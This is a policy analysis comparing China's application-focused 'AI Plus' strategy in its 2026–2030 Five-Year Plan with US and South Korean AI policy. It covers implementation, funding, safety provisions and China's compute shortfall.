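# China's application-first AI Plus strategy compared with United States and South Korean AI policy

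## The contrast drawn after China's March 2026 legislative session

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out the country's economic and social priorities for 2026 to 2030. One of the plan's central economic policies is AI Plus (also written AI+), a national initiative to use artificial intelligence in industry, science, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Commentators in China, South Korea and the United States soon contrasted the plan with the American approach. They described China as applying AI across its economy and the United States as trying to build the most capable AI.

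The congress meets each March in Beijing alongside the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body, and the two meetings are together called the Two Sessions. In 2026 the congress sat from 5 to 12 March and adopted the plan at its closing meeting, as Nishanth P reported in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. Beijing had already released recommendations for the plan in October 2025 and a draft on 6 March 2026. On 5 March, Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report, which sets goals for a single year. AI Plus had first appeared in the 2024 work report, and the State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in detail in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*.

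### The vocabulary of the comparison

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than training it, according to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on US-China competition from JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics. A country that wants AI used everywhere therefore also needs a great deal of compute.

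An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary dated 26 March 2026 from the Washington think tank Brookings, Kyle Chan notes that most of China's leading models are open-weight, while most of the top American ones are closed. Journalists often call open-weight models "open-source", though strictly that term covers more than the parameters.

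Adoption is the use of AI by a given firm, worker or household. Diffusion is its spread through an economy, measured by how deeply people use it as well as how many do. A factory with one AI inspection camera has adopted AI but adds almost nothing to diffusion. Chinese officials usually cite a penetration rate, the share of a stated group that has or uses a technology, so the figure depends heavily on the group chosen. In March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put adoption among large industrial enterprises at more than 30 percent, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). In December Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gave a penetration rate above 80 percent for "key industries", without explaining how it was calculated. The two figures describe different groups, so they do not show a rise from 30 to 80 percent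 in a year.

Chinese planners also treat AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one, such as the steam engine or electricity, that most industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention among its users. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, find this view of AI in the October recommendations. *China's Next Technology Push*, a German Marshall Fund commentary, ties it to Beijing's decision to prioritize broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The view supports that priority because, when most industries can use a technology, most of the economic gain probably lies with its users, who far outnumber its makers. But the definition also includes continued improvement, so someone who puts the best models first can accept the label too.

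The label is unrelated to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, though the two are easy to confuse, especially in Chinese. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's written forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), explains that the Chinese phrase for AGI translates as "general-purpose" AI and stresses the range of uses, while American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence. The Five-Year Plan contains one modest line encouraging the exploration of paths toward AGI, and the 2026 work report has no such line.

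### How commentators put it

The contrast appeared in print before the delegates voted. *'Two sessions', two paths* (2026), a South China Morning Post report of 7 March that ran under that title in The Star, described Chinese companies releasing open models that spread quickly through health care, energy and transport, and American companies selling closed, paid models that may be slower to enter daily life. It drew on a January report from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, which called the ability to deploy AI at scale the "real determinant of power" and said China might already be years ahead in it.

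Chinese state media gave a similar account. On 10 March Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026) described AI as moving rapidly from laboratories into factories, hospitals and supply chains, and cited analysts who saw it driving a new stage of economic development. Six days later China Daily (2026) contrasted Silicon Valley's hundreds of billions of dollars for ever-larger models with a cup of "AI milk tea", its symbol for AI in the everyday life of 1.4 billion people. These outlets have an interest in this account, because China's best models trail the American ones and the country looks stronger when the comparison isn't about who has the best model.

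South Korean coverage had a slightly different emphasis. Korea Economic Daily's *China seeks to overtake the US by adding AI to manufacturing* presented the draft plan as an attempt to win the same race through manufacturing, and emphasized a target of raising the digital economy from about 10.5 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent by 2030. Speakers at a Seoul seminar on 18 March described AI+ as central to industrial change, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Drive China's Quality Economic Growth Over the Next 5 Years* (2026). The state broadcaster China Media Group co-hosted the event, so it is weak evidence of what South Koreans thought of the plan unprompted. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, focused more on the chip industry, for which it expected Chinese demand in the near term and Chinese competition later.

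American accounts differed in how strongly they drew the contrast. Chan, at Brookings, wrote that the United States was obsessed with a "race to AGI" while Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* called the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward" and contrasted it with the regulatory question of whether Washington should review powerful models before their release. JPMorganChase published what is probably the clearest statement in May. It said the two governments hold different theories of how a country wins, with the United States betting that frontier capability will become an unassailable strategic advantage and China betting that adoption, scale and AI in physical systems will matter more in the end.

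By September the contrast was being drawn more starkly. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) described China as "obsessed with state control and adoption" and America as obsessed with building superior AI faster. Friendlier versions of the contrast leave out state control. VandeHei also misread China's goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, when the 90 percent target is for smart devices and AI agents.

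Some readers of the plan saw little or no contrast. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models on one index. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the DigiChina forum, granted that the two strategies can look like opposites. But he noted that the Five-Year Plan and the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and diffusion, and favor open models despite the safety risks. He saw the largest difference in how much the state itself does.

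### What a Five-Year Plan binds

The strength of the contrast depends partly on what sort of document the plan is. Modern plans have "long since given up their planning aura in favor of high-level ...", according to the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the same forum, although the name still suggests production quotas. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this one long on aspirations and short on specifics. One of his examples is a proposal to open more scientific data from state-funded projects to companies, which sounds sensible but does not specify which companies get the data, how much they get, or who decides.

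By itself, a line in the plan gives a private firm very little guidance about what it must do, but it indicates where public money is likely to go. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management notes that the plan calls for more government purchasing of compute services and domestic technology. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when agencies evaluate bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese-made AI processors. Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final because large public-sector contracts required it in practice. Sun concludes that the state shapes the conditions that lead firms to follow its priorities early, without directing them to build particular models or adopt particular chips.

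State-owned firms have less discretion. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises the central government's companies, told them to act as key providers of computing infrastructure and to spread AI across sectors. By September the commission had made these companies' own five-year plans more binding and backed them with 106 action plans for particular industries, according to Xinhua's Korean-language *中 중앙기업, '15차 5개년 계획' 본격 시동* (2026). The same report gives a planned investment of about 2 trillion yuan for the year, but this covers water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipe and logistics networks as well as computing. The AI part is more modest and more concrete, consisting of six operating computing clusters, each with on the order of ten thousand Chinese-made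 accelerator cards, and a published set of 100 model uses of AI across 20 industries.

Local governments also set AI policy. Chongqing, a municipality in southwest China, has issued its own five-year AI plan, whose priorities include robots and industry-specific AI agents. Whether a given statement in the national plan has practical effect therefore depends on the measures that ministries, state firms and cities adopt to implement it.

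### Governments' words, governments' orders and companies' choices

Much of the commentary relies heavily on state documents to describe China and on corporate spending to describe the United States. Brookings opens with the United States' obsession with AGI, citing as evidence the $650 billion of AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for the year. China Daily contrasts Silicon Valley with "China". JPMorganChase lists the Stargate initiative, along with faster energy permits and lighter regulation, among the ways the United States has supported frontier development, although Stargate is a private data center venture, which President Trump announced at the White House.

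The contrast combines claims about what governments say they want, what they fund, order or legislate, and what firms do, and each needs its own evidence. Chorzempa's list suggests that the two countries' stated policies are closer than their slogans imply. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noted that planners pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, so the Chinese text also supports more than one reading. Counting mentions of AI does not settle the matter, since Chorzempa finds 52 in the plan, against six in its predecessor, while the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds 30.

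Differences in state action are easier to see, and they are mostly in method. Washington has eased permits for data centers, cut regulation and restricted exports of advanced chips to China, while Beijing works through procurement, state firms and subsidies. Neither set of tools is specific to one goal. Easier data center permits help both companies that train frontier models and companies that sell cheap AI to hospitals, and Chinese compute clusters can serve either purpose.

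Company behavior is the hardest to classify by country. The founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. DeepSeek also gives its model weights away, which fits Beijing's support for open models. Sun sees this as a commercial bet that is rational for a firm short of compute and happens to serve the state's goals. If that is right, a Chinese firm can act in line with policy without policy being the cause. Customers do not choose models strictly by country either. In *비싼 미국 AI 왜 써?* ("Why use expensive American AI?"), a July article for ZDNet Korea, Jang Yu-mi (2026) described businesses that divide their work by difficulty between cheap Chinese open-weight models and high-performance ones, when they might have used American frontier models for everything.

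State and company action are especially hard to separate in China. The central state firms have developed their own foundation models, Xingchen and Jiutian, and are leading work on more than 100 specialized models for industry. This work probably reflects both government orders and the companies' own decisions.

### South Korea as a third case

South Korea's government is trying to develop AI models and spread their use at the same time, so it is a useful case for asking whether a country has to emphasize one over the other. It backs domestically built models under the name "sovereign AI" and promotes "AI transformation" (AX), its term for bringing AI into industry and public administration. It has far fewer resources than the United States or China. According to figures in the JPMorganChase report, installed data center capacity is 53.7 gigawatts in the United States, 31.9 in China, and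 6.6 in Japan and South Korea combined. South Korea does have a strong position in memory chips, which AI systems need, and a large manufacturing sector that can use AI.

At a roundtable in Seoul in April 2026, Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT Ryu Je-myung argued that advanced manufacturing could give South Korea an edge in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles or machinery, despite competition from global technology companies. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the executives and researchers there pointed to gaps in technology, data and industrial deployment.

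## What China's AI Plus policy orders and how it is carried out

Chinese cities and companies attached the label "AI+" to their own projects for years before AI Plus became national policy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*. Shanghai opened a pilot zone in 2019 that combined AI with research, manufacturing, daily life and transport, and in early 2020 Beijing's city government promised to cultivate an "AI+health" industry. The central government took up the phrase with a brief mention in the premier's 2024 work report. The 2025 report added large models, AI phones and computers, and robots. In the 2026 report, the government called for faster adoption of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with several steps on a user's behalf, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Because the practice was already spreading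 when the central government adopted it, some projects that now carry the label would probably have gone ahead without the national policy.

The State Council set out the detailed policy in August 2025 in its Opinions on AI Plus. In Chinese government, "opinions" are guidance from a higher body to lower ones, and the State Council addressed these to every ministry and provincial government. It put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, in charge of coordination. It set no budget and specified no penalty for ministries or provinces that do little. Zhu's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+* reports that within days the NDRC issued a roadmap with funding and reform measures and promised to prevent "disorderly competition".

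Ministries began issuing sector-specific plans that September. The legislature wrote AI Plus into the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, and on 3 November the NDRC held a press conference on how it would carry out the policy through 2030. Officials there also promised faster work on a national AI law, the subject of Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation").

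### Six fields and two percentages

The August 2025 Opinions cover six fields, and the Five-Year Plan repeats them with somewhat different examples. The plan's wording below comes from the English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, titled *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

| Field | Examples in the August 2025 Opinions | Examples in the Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|
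| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, new methods in philosophy and the social sciences | AI combined with quantum technology, life sciences, new materials and 6G |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and service; farm drones and robots | Regulating power systems, exploring for energy, forecasting output from new energy sources |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, companionship apps | "AI experience centers" for the public |
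| Welfare | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, elder care | Assisted diagnosis in primary-level clinics; robots for dangerous or understaffed work |
| Government | City services, public tenders, policing, environmental monitoring | Market supervision, workplace safety, disaster relief |
| Foreign cooperation | Open-source access and help for developing countries | A World AI Cooperation Organization and a Belt and Road platform |

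A ministry could probably justify almost any AI project under one of these headings. The State Council also listed eight kinds of support that the fields depend on. The first is better models, and the others are data, compute, help for application developers, open-source software, skilled people, law and funding, and security. So the founding text of AI Plus covers some development of the technology as well as its use.

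The State Council wants AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with all six fields by 2027, with a penetration rate above 70 percent for new smart devices and AI agents. By 2030 it wants that rate to exceed 90 percent and the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. By 2035 it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, but it sets no numerical target for that goal.

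The State Council's two percentages apply to "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". Elsewhere, the document lists these devices as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. The percentages have caused a lot of confusion. *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, described a target of integrating AI into 90 percent of China's economy by 2030. VandeHei made much the same mistake at Axios. The misreading is easy to make because the sentence on 2027 gives the goal of integrating AI with the six fields right before the 70 percent figure.

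The percentages are hard to interpret because the State Council published no formula for them, though they are not shares of the economy. If officials count households with at least one AI phone or other smart device, ordinary phone replacement could take China most of the way to 90 percent. If they count firms that let AI agents do real work, reaching 90 percent by 2030 would be extraordinary.

The Five-Year Plan sets no binding target for AI use. Eight of its 20 main indicators are binding, and these mostly cover pollution (including fine particles), energy, forests and food. None of the 20 measures AI use. The closest is the 12.5 percent target for the digital economy's core industries, which the government classes as "anticipatory", meaning that it expects the result but does not bind itself to it. The plan's list of AI Plus measures contains no numbers.

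Two other official figures are easy to mix up. In March, the NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that in November his agency gave the same amount for six "emerging pillar industries", which include integrated circuits, aerospace and biomedicine. Both figures measure what certain industries sell, not how much AI the rest of the economy uses.

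### How ministries and provinces fill in the details

The National Energy Administration acted first. In early September 2025, it and the NDRC issued a plan to bring energy-related AI to a "world-leading level" by 2030, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Sector plans for transport and resource recycling have also appeared.

The plan for manufacturing is unusually specific. Eight agencies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published it in January 2026 as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (available in English translation). By 2027, the agencies want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. They also want 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses that other firms can copy, and 1,000 model enterprises. Officials can check whether these things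 exist, but 1,000 agents could exist without many factories relying on them.

An appendix lists uses of AI by industry. Cement makers should use it to control their kilns and to predict the strength of clinker, the burnt material that they grind into cement. Steelmakers should trace defects back through the production process. Textile mills should monitor yarn tension to the micron and repair blemishes automatically, and manufacturers of power equipment should use AI to estimate how long components will last. Nearly all the verbs are promotional, such as "encourage", "support" and "guide", and a private cement maker that ignored the appendix would apparently break no rule.

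At the November press conference, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's innovation department, described how the agency plans to go further. Han (2026), in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* ("NDRC: improve the 'AI Plus' policy system"), reported that it will begin with jobs that are dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult. Mining comes first, followed by work at heights and emergency rescue. This is a sensible place to start, since moving people away from the coal face makes them safer even if output stays flat. The NDRC will also write more detailed plans for key industries and a guide that sorts possible uses into categories.

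With other departments, it has chosen a first batch of 136 large projects in which companies can test new products and business models, according to Zhou (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs"). The list serves emerging industries in general, not only AI.

Provinces and cities then write their own plans, as Chongqing has done, and the State Council told them to adapt the policy to local conditions. Local governments may also help some small firms directly. The manufacturing plan encourages them to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a company pays to develop or use AI. But the vouchers are optional, and local governments would presumably have to pay for most of them. The Jamestown Foundation warned in 2025 that local governments' lack of money could slow the spread of AI, along with a weak venture capital sector and the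 difficulty of the work. The benefits may be uneven, because a rich coastal city can afford vouchers more easily than an indebted inland one.

Another risk is that every province picks the same industries. The NDRC says it will use its plans and projects to steer localities toward different specialties, and the manufacturing plan warns against "rat race" competition.

### State firms and shared resources

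The manufacturing plan also only "encourages" the central government's own companies to go first, open their operations to AI trials, and develop industrial agents. The word probably carries more weight for these companies because, according to a translator's note to the plan, the State Council or Communist Party bodies appoint their leaders, and so decide the next appointment of any executive who ignores the encouragement. This part of the system looks most like an order, since the companies' own five-year plans are now more binding as well.

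A grid operator, an oil company or a state railway can also offer a large operation in which to try a product and years of records on which to train it, both of which are hard for a software start-up to buy. By September 2026, central state firms had gathered more than 1,000 "high-quality" datasets in energy, transport, low-carbon industry and finance, Xinhua reported. The manufacturing plan aims for only 100 by 2027. The two figures cover different fields, but the tenfold gap suggests that officials have no common definition of a high-quality dataset.

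The manufacturing plan calls its work on data "Model-Data Resonance". Officials are to list the data that industrial models need, and factories should appoint chief data officers and organize their records. Companies then train models on the data, and useful models should give factories a reason to collect more. The Five-Year Plan adds a national ledger of data resources and calls for datasets in education and health care. Much of this depends on whether companies will share records that may reveal how they make their products. The planners say they will explore ways to divide the revenue from data but have not set any shares.

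Pilot bases are test sites for applications that work in a demonstration but that factory operators would not yet trust on a main production line. The NDRC is building them in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, and more than 30 national bases now exist, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A base pools compute, models and data so that each company doesn't have to assemble its own. Its staff and partners test AI tools on real industrial problems and turn what works into standards that others can follow. If this works, the tenth factory to install a system should pay much less than the first. A company's participation places no general obligation on other firms.

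The same applies to most of the standards, at least for now. On 24 November the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 49 are for particular applications such as smart cities and intelligent manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Other countries haven't necessarily adopted the standards. Within China, standards have a more immediate use, because a mine or hospital that buys an AI system needs a way to specify what the system must do. Standards can also become mandatory, and in the Five-Year Plan the government promises to widen the coverage of mandatory national standards, though not specifically for AI.

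Compute is the most expensive shared resource. The government wants to link data centers into one national network that can match spare capacity with demand. An older program, "East-West Compute Transfer", puts data centers in western China, where land and power are relatively cheap, to serve customers in the crowded east. This suits model training and other jobs that aren't urgent. A camera system that rejects faulty parts on a moving line needs results too quickly to rely on a data center a thousand kilometers away, so the Five-Year Plan also allows some new capacity closer to users. The manufacturing plan promotes servers inside factories, including "all-in-one machines" that come with a Chinese model already installed.

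State telecom companies run platforms, such as Xirang, that schedule compute in this way. Unlike the advice to cement makers, the network comes with a lot of investment: it is one of the "Six Networks" of infrastructure that share the 2 trillion yuan state firms plan to invest this year. Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, reported that the agency's spokesperson discussed both the Six Networks and AI at a May briefing.

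### Where the money comes from

The manufacturing plan provides little new money. Agencies are to coordinate "existing funding channels" and use the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Caixin reported in October that this fund, which has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), had invested in a number of projects. By comparison, four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the fund is meant to draw in other investors and is only one of several Chinese sources.

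A larger source is state policy finance, which the government uses to get investment projects started. By late October it had placed 800 billion yuan, with the digital economy and AI among the priorities. The share for AI is unclear because "digital economy" could cover a data center, a factory network or an ordinary software upgrade, so the full 800 billion can't be counted as spending on AI Plus.

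Procurement may matter as much as investment. The Five-Year Plan promises more government purchases of compute and domestic technology. It also promises to improve the "first-unit, first-batch and first-version" policies, which help new equipment, materials and software find their first customers. Buyers of new industrial software often want proof that it works in a real plant, but the seller can't get that proof without a buyer. A state customer can be that first buyer, but if it buys something nobody needed, other companies learn very little from the sale about the product's value.

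The plan also promises to raise the extra tax deduction that companies get for research and development, a benefit that does not depend on an official choosing a project. This would help a firm developing a new battery as much as one building industrial AI, and it does nothing in particular for a factory that just wants to install a finished product.

### From the policy text to a site in Jinan

A project in Jinan, in the eastern province of Shandong, illustrates how these policies fit together. In August 2025 the State Council called for breakthroughs in industrial software and for a number of national pilot bases. The manufacturing plan of January 2026 again called for pilot bases, in key manufacturing sectors, and for building AI into industrial software to make design and production more efficient. The Five-Year Plan then specified software for research and design, production control,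 and operations management.

Inspur Yunzhou, which runs an online industrial platform, is building a national pilot base in Jinan's high-tech zone for almost exactly these three kinds of software. Xinhua quotes the base's technical lead, Shang Guangyong, as saying that it will carry out 20 demonstration uses and develop a testing model that others can copy. The aim is to take Chinese industrial software from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent". The company says the problems to solve include software that is hard to upgrade and that reflects a weak understanding of industrial settings.

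The wording matches so closely that the national documents very likely shaped the project, or at least the way its builders present it. Xinhua gives no cost for the base and no savings for any user, perhaps because it is still under construction, so it is unclear whether it will save anyone money. The operator, a platform company, should understand factories' software needs, but it presumably gains if the base's tests favor products that run on its platform.

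National figures don't fill this gap. Wang told the November press conference that China had more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI widely to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. According to China Daily, he said these uses had "shown potential" to improve efficiency and cut costs. That wording is cautious given the number of factories, and the newspaper reports no average saving.

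Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, gave a plausible reason why progress might be slow. He said the main obstacles in manufacturing are factories' strict requirements for data and reliability, their varied production settings, and the cost of projects, rather than the limits of large AI models. An error rate of one in fifty may be acceptable in an office chatbot, but in a factory controller it could ruin a batch of steel. If Yang is right, pilot bases and shared datasets address the correct problem, but each new type of factory will still need a lot of work of its own. An academic whom the Jamestown Foundation quoted in 2025 more bluntly called current combinations of AI with other fields "superficial".

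### Safety provisions and the missing AI law

The documents that promote AI also include rules and promises about its safety. In its August 2025 Opinions, the State Council listed black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias among AI's risks, and asked for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. The Five-Year Plan contains similar language and calls for risk management over an AI system's full life cycle. It also promises stronger security assessments and algorithm registration, and clearer rules on how developers, operators and users share responsibility when something goes wrong.

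The plan is less clear about what might go wrong. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the plan's only concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The newsletter describes the focus on general institutions as sensible for a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but regulators designing emergency drills will need to know which kinds of emergency to prepare for.

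Since 2022, China has required AI service providers to file with the authorities through an algorithm registry before offering their services to the public, The Star reported. As The Star describes it, the requirement would not seem to cover a steelworks that uses a model only to run its own furnaces, even though a mistake there could injure people. China also has rules on AI companions, data labeling and deepfakes.

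For factories, the manufacturing plan relies on softer measures. It calls for research on detecting deepfakes and on protecting industrial models and their training data from attack. It also calls for guidelines on reporting and sharing information about AI security risks, and policy standards for sorting AI systems into grades. Most of this is future work. In January 2026, the plan gave factory managers plenty of encouragement to install AI controllers but few instructions on how to show that they were safe.

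China has no single national AI law. So far the legislature has added AI provisions to other laws, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published in March, predicted that this would continue. In October 2025 lawmakers prepared an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law with provisions on the safe development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025). In August 2026 they reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Amending laws one at a time lets legislators deal with a known problem, such as who is responsible for a driverless car, but it is less suited to a general-purpose model that one company may sell to hospitals, banks and mines.

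Signals of a broader law have grown stronger this year. In March the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation. In May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But the official summary in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), which covers both bodies' agendas, lists no AI bill. In October legal scholars at Zhejiang University released a suggested draft. In November Wang said the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with separate legislation on data, compute, algorithms and important uses of AI, but he gave no date.

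Zhou's account of the press conference shows what such a law might contain. Wang described safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and regular reviews so that officials can change rules that no longer fit the technology. He also supported "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision and with some room for error. He said each sandbox would need entry and exit procedures and a plan for containing harm. On employment, he promised closer monitoring of jobs at risk and a social security system better adapted to changes in work.

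Wang said companies should disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. This could be the most useful item on the list, since other users of the same model could fix a fault before it harmed them. It is also the item that most needs legal force, because a company that reports a failure may lose customers to a competitor that keeps quiet. Wang spoke of promoting such reports but announced no penalty for hiding incidents.

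He also presented the problem as international, saying that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to one. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) ("AI safety challenges require all countries to respond together") reported his call for shared safety standards and joint warnings about vulnerabilities. In July, China had already published an action plan for cooperation on AI that covered eight areas, from data to open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

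The legislature has acted quickly on international AI cooperation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that on 6 November it ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. 38 countries have joined as founding members. China thus helped create an international body concerned partly with AI rules and standards before passing a general AI law at home.

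## Whether China is application-first by choice, by necessity or only in part

The AI Plus documents show that Beijing promotes the use of AI, but they don't establish why. Chinese leaders may think that using AI widely matters more than having the best model, in which case the policy should continue even if China gets far more compute. Or they may emphasize use because China cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier. If so, Chinese developers are likely to train larger models as soon as they can get more chips. "Application-first" may also describe only part of what China does, in which case substantial money and effort should already be going into frontier AI alongside AI Plus.

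### The evidence that Beijing chose this

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a panel that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI or chips, and that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on diffusion, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He was wrong about chips, because the State Council's passage on compute supports work on AI chips. The lack of any mention of AGI is weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it, because there is little reason to discuss AGI in a plan for getting AI into clinics and steelworks, even if another part of the government is working hard on it.

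Chan (2026), the Brookings fellow, made a broader claim in April, testifying to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want a general-purpose technology that will "turbocharge" many industries and services. He cited the national AI plan of 2017 as well as AI Plus. Washington did not restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022, so Chinese developers could still buy Nvidia's best products when the 2017 plan came out and when Shanghai opened its AI+ pilot zone in 2019. The preference therefore can't have begun as a response to a chip shortage, though a shortage may well have strengthened it later.

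Beijing also has domestic reasons to want AI in use. Arcesati notes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, that the leadership expects the technology to help with an aging population, weak consumption and crime. A slightly better score on a mathematics benchmark would do little for any of these problems. In May 2025, before AI Plus had a detailed plan, the American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* noted the leadership's emphasis on near-term diffusion.

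Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical AI to limits on compute and capital as well as to Beijing's priorities. The view that China simply chose this path would be much less plausible if the government obtained plenty of chips and then directed most of them to a few very large training runs.

### How short of compute China is

The shortage is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used satellite images to study a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) put the center's capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the Horinger center to stay far behind until at least 2028.

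This comparison uses H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 would therefore have a little over a million. The Horinger estimate rests partly on visible cooling equipment and a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent, so it could be off by a fair amount, but not by enough to close the gap with Colossus 2.

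China's main constraint is chips, much more than buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Its Chinese total is lower than JPMorganChase's, and it notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Even so, the US lead of about two to one in data center capacity is much smaller than its lead in AI chips.

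Horinger now runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and Huawei will put the newer Ascend 950 in a building due to open in 2028. Epoch AI's figures for that building work out to about half an H100 per new chip, and Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for weak individual chips by linking very many of them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 optically connected chips. These can deliver a lot of compute, but Chan notes that Huawei's systems use more power for the same work than comparable American ones.

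China also has trouble making enough chips. Chan told the committee that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that Cambricon planned 500,000 accelerators. He said fabrication was the main bottleneck. Chinese chip factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. They have to make several passes with older machines instead, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one.

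Epoch AI puts more weight on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times today. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

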